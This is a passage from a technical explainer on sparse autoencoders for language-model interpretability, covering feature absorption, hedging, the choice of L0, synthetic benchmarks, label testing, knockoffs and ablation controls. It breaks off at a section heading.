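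Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues first produced absorption in artificial data with four perpendicular features. An autoencoder with four learned features recovered all of them when they occurred independently. Independence was enough for this because the autoencoder had no spare learned features to represent combinations. When one feature could occur only alongside another, more general one, the autoencoder absorbed the general feature as described, but still recovered the two unrelated features.

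In one test, the specific feature occurred with the general one 95% of the time and alone otherwise, which led to partial absorption. The learned feature for the general one had an activation of 1.00 when the general feature occurred alone, but only 0.67 when both were present.

They then looked for absorption in Gemma-2-2B, using the public autoencoders for its residual stream. In layer 3, one learned feature detects words that start with S with an F1 score of 0.81. (F1, which has a maximum of 1, is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of the feature's activations that fall on S words, and recall, the share of S words that activate it.) This feature does not activate on "short", but a second feature, which responds to variants of that word, does. Its direction is only slightly similar to "starts with S", but it activates about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount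 of the S direction. Removing the second feature sharply reduced the model's preference for S as the first letter of "short". Removing only what was left of the feature after taking out its S component had no significant effect.

They found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and the rate was higher in wider and sparser dictionaries. It also occurred in TopK autoencoders, which have no sparsity penalty. In these autoencoders, using one learned feature to cover two underlying features frees one of the $k$ places for another learned feature.

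### Splitting

A wider dictionary may also split a general learned feature into several more specific ones. Bricken and colleagues described this splitting when they compared dictionaries of different sizes. In one public autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues found one feature for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens that start with an uppercase "L". To detect such splits, they trained a classifier on the most useful feature, then on the best two, and so on. If adding a feature raised F1 by more than 0.03, they took this as a sign that the feature covered part of the same concept.

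The merging calculation suggests why splitting occurs. If algebra and geometry share a "mathematics" direction but also have directions of their own, a combined feature for each subject incurs a smaller sparsity penalty than a general mathematics feature plus a specific one. Splitting is less harmful than absorption because the parts are easy to recognise and each can have a sensible concept label. Researchers sometimes want separate features for upper and lower case, but the neuron set of either feature only partly answers which neurons represent the letter L.

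### Too few learned features

Making the dictionary smaller reduces absorption but causes another kind of mixing. When there are fewer learned features than underlying ones, a learned feature can lower the reconstruction error by including part of a correlated feature that has no learned feature of its own. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) call this hedging in *Feature Hedging*.

Their simplest example has one learned feature and two perpendicular underlying features, $a$ and $b$, where $b$ occurs only with $a$. The input is $a$ alone with probability 0.3 and $a + b$ with probability 0.1. Suppose the autoencoder uses the same unit vector as encoder and decoder, at an angle $\theta$ from $a$ towards $b$. Leaving out the sparsity penalty and the constant vector, the expected reconstruction error is

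$$0.3\sin^2\theta + 0.1\,(1-\sin 2\theta).$$

The error is 0.1 at $\theta = 0$, where the learned feature matches $a$ exactly, and reaches its minimum of 0.07 at about 17 degrees. The best direction for reconstruction is therefore about $0.96a + 0.29b$, a mixed feature. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso calculated the loss with and without a sparsity penalty and found that the penalty did not move the minimum.

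The direction of the error depends on the correlation. When $b$ was less likely in the presence of $a$, the learned feature included a negative component of $b$, and a stronger sparsity penalty again did not help. When the two features were positively correlated but could each occur alone, a strong enough penalty prevented the mixing. When they were independent, the learned feature matched $a$, although the constant vector absorbed the average contribution of $b$. In the correlated cases, the autoencoder recovered both features when it had a second learned feature.

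To measure hedging in language models, the researchers added 64 new learned features to a trained dictionary and continued training it, alongside an unmodified copy for comparison. If the old features had contained parts of the new ones, their decoder directions should shift more along the new features' directions than along random ones. In Gemma-2-2B, this shift was largest in dictionaries with 4,096 features or fewer, and still above zero in the largest dictionary, which had 65,536. One new feature responded to stylesheets in web pages. The old feature that lost the most of the new feature's direction responded to the HTML attribute "rel", which web pages use to link stylesheets, among other things.

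Changing the dictionary's size therefore reduces one error but increases the other. Matryoshka autoencoders, which require successively larger portions of the dictionary to reconstruct the input on their own, have the same tradeoff within a single dictionary. The small portions discourage absorption because their general features must help reconstruct the input without the specific ones, but their small size causes hedging. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso gave the small portions less weight in the loss, which let the two errors partly cancel and improved several test scores on Gemma. They did not expect one weighting to suit every feature.

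### The wrong number of active features

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that L0 has a correct value, the average number of underlying features active on an input, although researchers usually treat it as a free choice between sparsity and accurate reconstruction. If an autoencoder can use only five learned features for an input with eleven underlying ones, it reconstructs more of the input when each learned feature also includes parts of other underlying features that usually occur with it.

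Setting L0 even slightly too low can cause learned features to mix. In the researchers' first experiment, an average of two out of five underlying features were active at a time, and the first tended to occur with each of the others. With L0 set to 2, a BatchTopK autoencoder recovered all five. With L0 set to 1.8, the learned features for the other four each acquired part of the first. This second run started from the correct solution, so training moved the autoencoder away from it. When the researchers reversed the correlations, so that the first feature tended not to occur with the others, the other four each acquired a negative part of it instead. In a language model, they expect this to produce nonsensical combinations, such as a "French poetry" feature with a negative component of "Harry Potter". Neurons for Harry Potter could then appear, with negative weights, in the neuron set for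 French poetry.

A larger experiment had 50 underlying features, with eleven active on average:

| L0 setting | Result |
|---|---|
| 5 | Every learned feature was mixed, and the most frequent ones were affected most |
| 11 | The autoencoder recovered all 50 features |
| 18 | Some learned features were mixed, but many were correct |

At an L0 of 5, the trained autoencoder had a mean squared error of 2.73. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also built an autoencoder from the 50 correct directions, and at the same L0 its error was 4.88. Most papers on new designs compare autoencoders by reconstruction at equal sparsity, and a researcher who did that here would reject the correct dictionary. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that when L0 is too low, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the reconstruction error, so small changes towards mixed features reduce the error.

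Mistakes from setting L0 too low are also harder to undo than mistakes from setting it too high. When the researchers started training with L0 too high and gradually lowered it to 11, the autoencoder still learned the correct features. When they started too low and raised it, many features remained wrong.

The correct L0 for a language model is unknown. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate it from the average similarity between decoder directions, which should rise when many learned features contain parts of the same underlying features. In the synthetic data, this average was lowest at the correct L0. In Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, it rose sharply below an L0 of about 200. Classifiers that used only a few learned features to detect labelled concepts also performed best near that L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most public autoencoders are too sparse, since many have an L0 below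 100.

The figure of 200 is a rough guide at best. In one layer of Gemma, the similarity hardly changed over a wide range of higher L0 values, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend the measure mainly for ruling out an L0 that is far too low. The work on absorption found the cleanest first-letter features at an L0 of 25 to 50 in the first half of Gemma's layers and 50 to 100 in the second half, but warned against inferring an optimum from this. There may be no single correct L0, since at 750 Chanin and Garriga-Alonso saw signs that the value was too high for some learned features and too low for others.

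### Larger tests with known answers

These small experiments isolate one problem at a time. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether four common designs could recover a much larger set of features. They used 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions as the underlying features and generated inputs with an average of 20 active features. Each dictionary had 3,200 learned features and an L0 of 20, so neither a small dictionary nor a wrong L0 could explain a failure. They counted an underlying feature as recovered if its cosine similarity with some decoder direction was above 0.8.

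In one version, all features were equally common. In the other, their frequencies ranged from about three in a million inputs to about one in sixteen, which is closer to what researchers see in practice.

| Design | Recovered, equal frequencies | Recovered, uneven frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | 3 of 3,200 features | 7–9% |
| JumpReLU | almost none | 7–9% |
| Matryoshka | almost none | 7–9% |

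Explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction reproduces, was a poor indicator of failure. It was about 71% for all four designs when frequencies were uneven, and about 67% for the three that failed when frequencies were equal.

When feature frequencies were uneven, the autoencoders mainly recovered the most common features. The most common 8% of features account for more than half of all feature occurrences, so an autoencoder can miss most features and still reconstruct much of the data. This doesn't explain the failures when all features were equally common. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK succeeded because its strict limit on every input leaves less room for alternative solutions, but they did not test this.

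The test is also severe, because it has so many random directions in 100 dimensions that the closest neighbour of a typical feature has a cosine similarity of about 0.35 to it. By a rough calculation, even if an encoder used the correct directions, interference alone would make several dozen inactive features produce responses as strong as that of a typical active one.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built *SynthSAEBench*, a benchmark with less interference but more of the structure they expect in language. It has 16,384 underlying features in 768 dimensions, and a typical feature has a similarity of about 0.15 to its closest neighbour. Many features belong to hierarchies, where a specific feature can occur only with its more general parent, and features are also correlated in other ways. About 34 features are active on an average input. The recommended dictionary has only 4,096 learned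 features, because dictionaries for real language models are probably also too small.

The researchers paired each learned feature with the underlying feature it most resembled and measured how well it detected that feature. The best design, a Matryoshka autoencoder, reached an average F1 of about 0.88. Simple classifiers trained on the correct labels reached 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features, so the activations contained the information needed to detect them. Raising L0 increased recall but reduced precision.

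Better reconstruction again did not mean better features. The Matryoshka design recovered features best despite its poor explained variance. Matching Pursuit, which selects learned features one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before choosing the next, had the best explained variance but recovered features poorly. When the researchers represented the same features in fewer dimensions, its explained variance rose while its recovery got worse. They concluded that its more flexible selection procedure was exploiting accidental overlaps between directions.

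An F1 of 0.88 is much more encouraging than a recovery rate of 7–9%, but the two numbers measure different things. The F1 score averages over learned features, comparing each with its best match, so missing the thousands of underlying features that the dictionary has no room for doesn't lower it. Both tests also assume that activations are sums of fixed directions, which is the case researchers designed sparse autoencoders for. Failures in these tests are therefore hard to blame on the way a real model represents its features. Success would be weaker evidence, because nobody knows how many features a language model has or how strongly they correlate.

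### When recovery is possible

Mathematicians have proved that sparse features are recoverable under certain conditions. One of the older results that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso cite in *Sparse but Wrong* is a 2003 theorem by David Donoho and Michael Elad. It assumes that the directions are already known and concerns which of them are active on a given input. If $\mu$ is the largest absolute cosine similarity between any two directions, a combination of $k$ active features is the only one that sparse whenever

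$$k < \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\mu}\right).$$

For $\mu = 0.1$, this condition guarantees a unique answer for up to five active features. In the test by Korznikov and colleagues, the most similar pair among the 3,200 directions probably has a similarity of about 0.5, so the guarantee covers only one active feature. TopK still recovered nearly all the directions from inputs with about 20 active features, so the condition is far from necessary for recovery.

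Other theorems deal with the harder problem of learning the directions. In 2012, Daniel Spielman and colleagues gave efficient algorithms that exactly recover the directions when there are as many of them as dimensions, a condition that excludes superposition. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) presents a proof of feature recovery for sparse autoencoders. Such proofs show that the method can work, but they apply only to activations that meet their assumptions, which researchers can't yet verify for a language model.

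Choosing an autoencoder also means making an assumption about how concepts are arranged, because each design suits a particular arrangement (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025, *Projecting Assumptions*). A ReLU or JumpReLU feature applies a threshold to a weighted sum, so it responds to everything on one side of a flat boundary and can isolate a concept only if a flat boundary separates it from the others. TopK features compete with one another, which allows more flexible boundaries, but every concept gets the same number of active features however complex it is.

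The researchers tested these limits with artificial clusters of points, each standing for a concept. ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders reached an F1 of 1 on a cluster that a straight line could separate from the rest, but at most 0.5 on a cluster that no straight line could separate. In a second test, five clusters varied in 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. TopK explained at least 80% of the variation in a cluster only when $k$ was larger than the cluster's number of dimensions, while the other designs adjusted the number of active features to suit each cluster.

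Hindupur and colleagues then built an autoencoder that responds to the distance between an input and a set of learned reference points. It reached an F1 of 1 on both kinds of cluster and the highest F1 on activations from a vision model. They don't claim it is the best design in general, because it assumes that concepts lie at a distance from one another. Their tests also used mutually exclusive concepts, whereas many features can be active on the same token of text. Still, their results show that a concept's absence from a dictionary is weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it, because another design might find it.

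### What makes a check independent

For a real model, researchers have no list of correct features to compare the learned ones with, so they need other evidence. A check is independent if neither the training loss nor the labelling used its evidence.

Low reconstruction error on new text is not independent evidence that the assignment is right, because training minimised the same error, and mixed features can score better on it than correct ones. Similarly, if someone wrote a feature's concept label from the examples that activate it most strongly, the label will fit those examples whether or not it fits the feature elsewhere. For the "starts with S" feature in Gemma, those examples would not show that the feature fails to activate on "short". A tester could discover this by collecting words that start with S before looking at the feature's activations.

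A researcher can also intervene by changing a neuron or a learned feature and observing the model's output. This provides another kind of independent evidence, because the training loss did not use that output.

Retraining with a different seed is only a partly independent check, because it changes the random starting weights but usually keeps the same loss and data. If a feature reappears, it was probably not an accident of the starting weights. It could still be a mixed feature, because merging and absorption reduce the loss in the same way in every run.

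## Testing the feature and its neurons on new inputs

If a learned feature represents Arabic script, it should activate on Arabic script in new documents but not on other text. Testing this takes two separate sets of inputs, one for writing the feature's label and one for checking it.

### Specificity and sensitivity

The tester needs a way to recognise the concept without consulting the feature. For Arabic script, Bricken and colleagues relied on the fact that its characters occupy known blocks of Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number. They scored text by

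$$\log \frac{P(s \mid \text{Arabic script})}{P(s)},$$

where $s$ is the string in question, the numerator is its estimated probability within Arabic script and the denominator is its probability in the training data as a whole. A high score marks the string as Arabic. With such a score, one can estimate

$$\text{specificity} = P(\text{concept} \mid \text{feature fires}), \qquad \text{sensitivity} = P(\text{feature fires} \mid \text{concept}).$$

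These are the same as precision and recall in the F1 score. In medicine, "specificity" instead means the share of healthy people who test negative.

Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature fires. That share is 25% when the feature is barely active and 98% when its activation is above 5. Someone who looked only at the strongest examples would think the feature was a nearly perfect Arabic detector and miss that three-quarters of its weakest activations are on other text.

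Even 25% is about 190 times the overall rate, so the weak activations are not random. Some may be on Arabic text that the score missed, and others may come from interference between features that share neurons. In the earlier three-neuron example, the encoder weights (0.92, 0.44, −0.33) cancelled the Korean feature's response to HTTP requests. If training had stopped with the third weight at −0.2, an HTTP request would produce a response of about 0.2, a tenth of the response to Korean text. Strong activations of such a feature would still indicate Korean text, but many of its weak ones would not.

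How much weak activations matter depends on how the feature is used. A feature contributes to the reconstruction in proportion to its activation, so a weak activation adds little. When Bricken and colleagues weighted each token by activation, most of the total came from Arabic text. But anyone who uses the feature as an on/off detector counts weak and strong activations equally, and should therefore choose a threshold and report the feature's specificity above it.

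A sensitivity test starts with examples of the concept and checks where the feature fails to fire. In a random sample of text, the Arabic feature missed five examples of the prefix "al-", the Arabic equivalent of "the", and another feature specific to Arabic script fired on all five. The model also splits many Arabic characters into two tokens. The feature typically fires only on the second, and a different feature covers the first. Over 40 million tokens, the correlation between the feature's activation and the Arabic score was 0.74. The label "Arabic script" is therefore somewhat too broad, and the feature's neuron set covers only part of how the model represents the script.

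A disagreement can also come from a flaw in the test. For a feature that fires on DNA sequences, Bricken and colleagues modelled DNA as random strings of the letters A, T, C and G. This test missed sequences with spaces, punctuation or missing letters, which the feature did detect. It also had to consider at least two tokens at a time, because a token such as "CAT" can appear in DNA or in a sentence about pets. Reading a sample of the disagreements can help show whether the feature or the test is wrong. Bricken and colleagues chose concepts that are easy to define in this way, and acknowledged that text about fantasy games, for example, would be difficult. For most concepts, a person or a language model has to label the test inputs.

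The proportion of test tokens that contain the concept affects a feature's specificity but not its sensitivity. Suppose a feature fires on 90% of Arabic tokens and on 0.1% of all others. If half the test tokens are Arabic, its specificity is 99.9%. In ordinary text, where 0.13% are Arabic, its specificity is only 54%, because false detections are almost as common as correct ones. Its sensitivity is 90% in both cases. A tester can therefore measure sensitivity on a collection rich in the concept, but should measure specificity on text with realistic proportions, or correct for the difference.

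### Near misses and labels with several parts

Randomly chosen text is rarely a hard test of a label. For example, almost any description that mentions Arabic will separate Arabic web pages from English recipes. Harder negatives for the Arabic feature would be Hebrew text, English articles about Egypt, and Arabic words in Latin letters. Persian and Urdu are also useful because they are different languages written in Arabic script. The feature fires on both, so "Arabic script" is a better label than "Arabic language".

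Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, automated the search for such cases. They use a similarity measure to find close negatives, which are sentences that resemble the ones that activate a feature but do not activate it themselves. They report that these sentences disprove wrong explanations more effectively and expose biases in existing methods. The automatic explanations they set out to improve tended to be too broad and to give each feature only one meaning. They propose a structured explanation with several components, which a tree-based search refines step by step.

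Dividing a label into components is useful for mixed features. Suppose one learned feature fires on both Korean text and HTTP requests. The single description "text that is not ordinary English" fits all of its activations, so specificity looks excellent, but sensitivity is poor because the feature does not fire on French, DNA or Python code. The label "Korean text or HTTP requests" passes both tests, and readers can see from it that the neuron set may combine the neurons of two concepts. But a label with enough parts can fit any list of examples, so each part needs its own test on new inputs.

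Near misses are especially important for abstract labels, because text about an abstract subject usually has a recognisable style too. In *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) inserted tokens into other text to see whether the tokens were enough to activate features that seem to represent reasoning. They also looked for counterexamples, including versions of the strongest reasoning examples on which a feature no longer fired. The conference version, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, concludes that in the settings they studied, sparse decompositions can favour simple patterns that merely occur alongside reasoning.

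Researchers with thousands of features to check often have one language model label them and another score how well the labels predict activations. These scores are a weak guide to whether a feature is mixed. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) proves that, beyond some point, making features less polysemantic must reduce sparsity or reconstruction accuracy, so a good measure of polysemanticity should reflect that tradeoff. On autoencoders for Gemma and GPT-2, scores from language models reflected it less well than far simpler measures did. Dictionaries with random parts can also get respectable label scores.

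### Do the neurons and the feature fire together?

A feature can have the right label but the wrong set of neurons. We can also test the set on new inputs by checking, for each neuron, whether its activation changes when the feature fires and whether the feature fires when the neuron is strongly active.

An autoencoder that works directly on neuron activations computes a feature's response from those neurons, so some agreement between the feature and its neurons is guaranteed. But the encoder uses hundreds or thousands of neurons, and the neuron set includes only a few of them. The test shows whether those few account for most of the feature's behaviour.

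Shabalin and Piotrowski ran both tests on neuron features, which are transcoder features that each match a single neuron. These are the easiest case. In the first test, they used the neuron's activation to predict whether the feature would fire on a token. They measured this by AUC, the probability that the neuron is more active on a random token where the feature fires than on a random token where it does not. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Because a feature may match a neuron's negative activations, they subtracted any AUC below 0.5 from 1. The median AUC was at least 0.977.

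The median AUC can be high even when many pairs score poorly. Among the pairs in Gemma 3 4B that Shabalin and Piotrowski matched by output weights alone, the median was also 0.977, but 29% scored below 0.7. The median also varied by layer: it was 0.998 at layer 20 and 0.555 at layer 10.

A typical neuron feature fires only about a third as often as its neuron, so the neuron is often active when the feature is not. The AUC can still be high when firing is rare, so a high AUC does not justify giving the neuron the feature's label. Suppose a feature fires on 0.1% of tokens, and its neuron is active on those and on another 0.2%. Even if the neuron's activation level doesn't distinguish between these two groups of tokens, the AUC is about 0.999, because the neuron is inactive on nearly all the tokens where the feature is inactive.

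Shabalin and Piotrowski also checked how highly the neuron ranks when its feature fires. At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the neuron's median rank was 12 out of 10,240 when the feature was the strongest on a token, and about 250 when the feature was the 32nd strongest. So the link between feature and neuron is weaker at low activations, as is the link between the Arabic feature and its concept.

Testing each neuron separately can be too strict when a feature is assigned several neurons. In the three-neuron example, the second neuron is equally active on Korean text and HTTP requests, so it cannot predict the Korean feature on its own. It still belongs to the set because it is part of the Korean pattern. A fairer test fits a simple classifier to predict the feature from all the assigned neurons together, then scores it on new text. Repeating the test with an equally large set of other neurons with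 similar activity provides a baseline. If the baseline does nearly as well, the assignment has identified little that is specific to the feature.

Shabalin and Piotrowski's test of whether a language model can tell units apart offers one way to check whether a neuron means the same thing across its whole activation range. They showed Claude Haiku 4.5 ten excerpts that activate one unit and ten that activate another, then asked which unit a further excerpt came from. To cover the whole range, they ranked each unit's excerpts by activation, divided them into ten equal groups and drew one from each. Neurons were noticeably harder to tell apart than transcoder features when the model saw these excerpts, but not when it saw the strongest ones.

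The researchers found that a neuron's broader activations form several coherent clusters. A neuron can therefore appear to represent one concept at its highest activations but respond to several others at lower ones. If the two units respond to very different subjects, the judge can succeed at the task by noticing the subject, so a good score does not show that a narrow label is right.

### Searching thousands of candidates

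Often a researcher instead starts with a concept and looks for the feature or neuron that detects it best. When many candidates are tested, one is likely to score well by chance. Suppose 10,000 neurons have nothing to do with a concept, and the researcher tests each on 100 sentences that contain it and 100 that do not. Their AUCs will vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.04, and the best will typically reach about 0.66. On new sentences, that neuron's AUC would fall back to around 0.5.

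Choosing other settings by their test scores has a similar effect. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared neurons with transcoder features on 113 standard classification tasks, on subjects such as sentiment, factual recall and toxicity. In Gemma 3 4B, the best single neuron had an average AUC of 0.877 and the best single transcoder feature had 0.849. Both figures are somewhat too high because, for each task, they reported the result from the layer with the highest test score.

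A candidate can detect the concept reliably in the test and still represent something else. This happened with the two-word phrases. None of the chosen neurons had the phrase in its strongest example, whereas most of the chosen transcoder features did. Shabalin and Piotrowski nevertheless report a mean AUC of 0.988 for the neurons. Their detailed results show that it takes a group of eight neurons to reach this level, but even the best single neuron averages 0.85 to 0.89, depending on the layer.

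Both results can be true because every test text contained at least one of the two words. A neuron could score well by being slightly more active on "public health" than on "public" or "health" alone, even if it responded far more strongly to unrelated text. Tests therefore need ordinary text as well as close negatives, because ordinary text can reveal a unit's other meanings. The problem may also vary with model design. Gemma 4 26B is a mixture-of-experts model, which has many more neurons and uses only some of them on each token. In this model, 20.1% of the chosen neurons had the phrase in their strongest example.

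### Controlling false discoveries

Knockoffs are a statistical method for limiting the errors that come from testing many candidates. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) applies them to a sparse autoencoder for the residual stream of Pythia-70M to find learned features associated with whether a film review is positive or negative.

The method creates an artificial copy, or knockoff, of each feature. The copies have the same correlations with one another and with the other features as the originals do, but they contain no information about the reviews beyond what the originals contain. Enkhbayar fitted one classifier to the originals and copies together, with a penalty that keeps most coefficients small, and computed

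$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde{\beta}_j|,$$

where $\beta_j$ is the coefficient of feature $j$ and $\tilde{\beta}_j$ is that of its copy. If a feature adds nothing to the prediction, its copy is just as likely to receive the larger coefficient, so $W_j$ is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of strongly negative values therefore estimates how many of the strongly positive ones are due to chance. The method selects every feature with $W_j \ge t$, using the smallest threshold $t$ for which

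$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{j : W_j \ge t\}} \le q.$$

Here $\#$ means "the number of", and $q$ is the highest acceptable false-discovery rate, which is the expected share of selected features that are mistakes. With $q = 0.1$ and 4,096 sentences, Enkhbayar selected 129 of 512 features at a threshold of 0.158. That selection satisfies the formula only if at most 11 features had a value of −0.158 or lower.

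The guarantee depends on the copies having the right distribution. Enkhbayar generated them as though the features followed a normal distribution, but learned features are never negative and are often exactly zero. Enkhbayar also writes that the method assumes nothing about normality, which does not fit how the copies were generated. The guarantee limits only the average proportion of false discoveries over many repetitions of the experiment, so more than 10% of these particular 129 features could be false discoveries.

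The study tested only the 512 most active features out of 32,768, because the method needs more sentences than features. This excluded rare features, which may be the most specific. Enkhbayar concludes that about 75% of the tested features carry no signal relevant to sentiment, but a feature can carry such a signal and still fail to pass the threshold. For example, a feature that duplicates another may fail because the classifier needs only one of them. Enkhbayar also interprets strongly negative values as signs of misleading features, although some such values are expected by chance and the method uses them to set the threshold.

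Knockoffs test whether a feature is associated with a particular label, here sentiment, so a false discovery in this sense is also different from a spurious feature. A feature that represents film titles perfectly could fail this test, while a mixed feature that includes some praise words could pass it.

### Separate data and matched controls

Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues (2026) used a more demanding protocol in *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*. They studied PolarBERT, a transformer that reconstructs the direction of neutrinos from pulses of light in IceCube, a detector in the Antarctic ice. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 1,024 learned features on the 256 numbers in which the model summarises each event. The study tests learned features and their labels rather than neuron sets, because these 256 numbers are not MLP neurons.

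The researchers divided a million simulated events into five sets that do not overlap:

| Share of events | Use |
|---|---|
| 75% | Training the autoencoder |
| 10% | Checking its reconstructions and choosing its settings |
| 7% | Finding candidate features for a concept |
| 6% | Testing those candidates |
| 2% | Testing what happens when one changes a feature |

The first step tests for association. For each concept, they ranked the features by how well their activations separated events with the concept from events without it, and required an AUC of at least 0.75 for a main candidate. They then scored the same candidates on the next set of events without adjusting any threshold.

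The second step, selectivity, tests whether a candidate tracks the concept or something correlated with it. One concept was "clean" events, which have hardly any pulses of the kind that the detector records only partly, a kind more likely to be noise. Clean events also tend to be brighter, so a brightness feature could be mistaken for a cleanliness feature. The researchers therefore compared clean and noisy events that were similar in other respects, such as the number of pulses, total light and the neutrino's true direction. They kept a candidate only if it still separated the two groups.

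The table uses four of the candidates for "clean" to show what this step adds. Enrichment is how many times more common clean events are among the top 1% of a feature's activations than among all events. The last score is the lowest the feature received under any of the matching schemes.

| Feature | AUC | Enrichment in top 1% | Lowest AUC after matching | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 640 | 0.913 | 15.4 | 0.818 | Accepted |
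| 1006 | 0.698 | 14.9 | 0.699 | Kept as secondary |
| 751 | 0.631 | 6.1 | 0.550 | Rejected |
| 946 | 0.601 | 15.2 | 0.510 | Rejected |

After matching, feature 946 is barely better than chance, although it looks as good as feature 640 when both are judged by their strongest examples. On the separate test events, feature 640 scored 0.911, almost the same as before, and 0.787 under the strictest matching. Most of the 1,024 features matched none of the concepts the researchers tried.

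Matching cannot separate a concept from a possible confounder when the two nearly always occur together. For features that respond to noisy events, for example, Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues could not match on the number of ordinary pulses, because clean and noisy events hardly overlap in that number. In such cases, one can sometimes change the inputs instead. The researchers added artificial noise pulses to events and ran them through the model again. The activation of the noise feature rose and that of feature 640 fell, as expected from the features' labels. With text, one could similarly change a single word in a sentence.

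Researchers can also use the tests to correct a label without rejecting the feature. Feature 640 still separated bright events from dim ones among clean events only, with an AUC of 0.821, so the researchers labelled it "bright and clean" rather than just "clean".

A feature can pass all these tests without contributing to the model's predictions. Removing feature 640 changed the error in PolarBERT's predicted direction by only 0.03 degrees, about as much as removing unrelated features did. The feature's information may be left over from an earlier stage of training, in which the model had to predict the total amount of light in each event.

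## Intervening on the feature and on its neurons

Training an ordinary sparse autoencoder doesn't use the model's output, so if removing the Arabic feature makes the model worse at predicting Arabic, that is independent evidence that the model uses the feature.

Some researchers add the model's output to the autoencoder's loss, and a test on that output is then not independent of the training. Transcoders are an intermediate case because they are trained to reproduce an MLP block's output but not the model's prediction.

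### Three interventions

To intervene, one runs the model up to the autoencoder's layer, changes the activation vector $x$, and runs the rest of the model from the changed vector $x'$. The effect is the difference from an ordinary run.

Removing learned feature $i$ means computing its activation with the encoder and subtracting its contribution:

$$x' = x - f_i(x)\,d_i.$$

On inputs where the feature is inactive, this changes nothing.

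Switching off the feature's neuron set means setting $x'_j = 0$ for every neuron $j$ in the set and leaving the other neurons unchanged. Some researchers use each neuron's average activation instead of zero. Either way, the intervention ignores the size and sign of the decoder weights, and it changes the neurons' activations even on inputs where the feature is inactive.

Raising the feature means choosing a value $c$, such as the highest activation seen in a large sample, and adding whatever is missing:

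$$x' = x + \big(c - f_i(x)\big)\,d_i.$$

Researchers call this intervention pinning when they hold the feature at $c$ on every token, and steering when they want to change what the model writes.

Removing a feature tests whether a behaviour depends on it, and raising the feature's activation tests whether the feature can produce that behaviour where it would otherwise be absent. A feature may pass one test and fail the other.

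### When features share neurons

Subtracting a feature and switching off its neurons have different effects if another feature uses some of the same neurons. In the earlier three-neuron example, the decoder directions were (0.8, 0.6, 0) for Korean text and (0, 0.6, 0.8) for HTTP requests. If an HTTP request contains Korean text and both features have an activation of 2, the neurons' activations are (1.6, 2.4, 1.6).

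| Intervention | Activations afterwards | Loss of the HTTP pattern's squared length |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract the Korean feature | (0, 1.2, 1.6) | 0% |
| Switch off the Korean feature's two neurons | (0, 0, 1.6) | 36% |

Switching off the neurons removes the HTTP feature's component on the middle neuron, which is $0.6^2 = 0.36$ of the feature's squared length. If the model then handles the request badly, the damage to the HTTP feature may be the cause. The same damage occurs on HTTP requests without Korean, where subtracting the Korean feature would have no effect.

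Switching off a neuron set can also remove too little of the feature. If the set covers 90% of the feature's squared decoder weight, the part of the feature carried by the other neurons remains.

A compromise is to subtract the feature's contribution only from the neurons in the set, replacing each such neuron's activation $x_j$ with $x'_j = x_j - f_i(x)\,d_{ij}$. If this changes the output nearly as much as subtracting the whole feature, the set contains the neurons through which the feature affects the output. If it changes the output much less, the set is incomplete, even if the feature itself is sound.

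### Controls

Almost any change to a model's activations affects its output a little, so the effect of removing a feature should be compared with a control. One control is to remove other learned features that fire about as often, because a feature active on half of all inputs will usually have a larger average effect than one active on 1%, regardless of what they represent. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues compared removals with twenty matched controls in their neutrino model. They called a feature causal only if its effect was larger than the controls', exceeded a minimum fixed in advance, and went in the direction expected from the feature's label.

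The comparison can also include features from other dictionaries, such as ones with random parts, which can score about as well as trained dictionaries on some tests of causal editing.

For a neuron set, the simplest control is a random set of the same size. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* uses this control on sets that the researchers chose by their estimated influence on six tasks, including addition and multiple-choice science questions. They switched off each set, then an equally large random set from the rest of the model, and compared the losses in accuracy. Switching off neuron sets that recurred in at least half of a task's examples typically reduced accuracy far more than switching off the random sets.

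The researchers also switched off the sets for the other tasks. Performance on a task fell much more when they switched off its own neurons than when they switched off another task's. The difference was only 0.7 or 5.4 percentage points for sets of whole attention heads and MLP blocks, depending on how they had estimated influence. These larger components had done well against random sets on most tasks, but mainly because they matter for almost everything. A test of a neuron set for Arabic script should therefore compare it with the sets for Hebrew and Korean as well as random ones.

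The autoencoder does not reconstruct the activations perfectly, so $x = \hat{x} + e$, where $e$ is the reconstruction error. If a researcher removes a feature from $\hat{x}$ and passes the result to the model, this also discards $e$, which may affect the output more than removing the feature does. The subtraction formula keeps $e$ because it starts from $x$.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) used the subtraction formula on the residual stream of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The autoencoder had a normalised squared error of 0.21, while one of the main ablations removed an average of only 5.7% of the activation vector's length. If the reconstruction had replaced the original activation, its error could easily have hidden the ablation's effect. The alternative to subtraction is to use the reconstruction in both runs and remove the feature in only one.

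### Removing and pinning the Arabic feature

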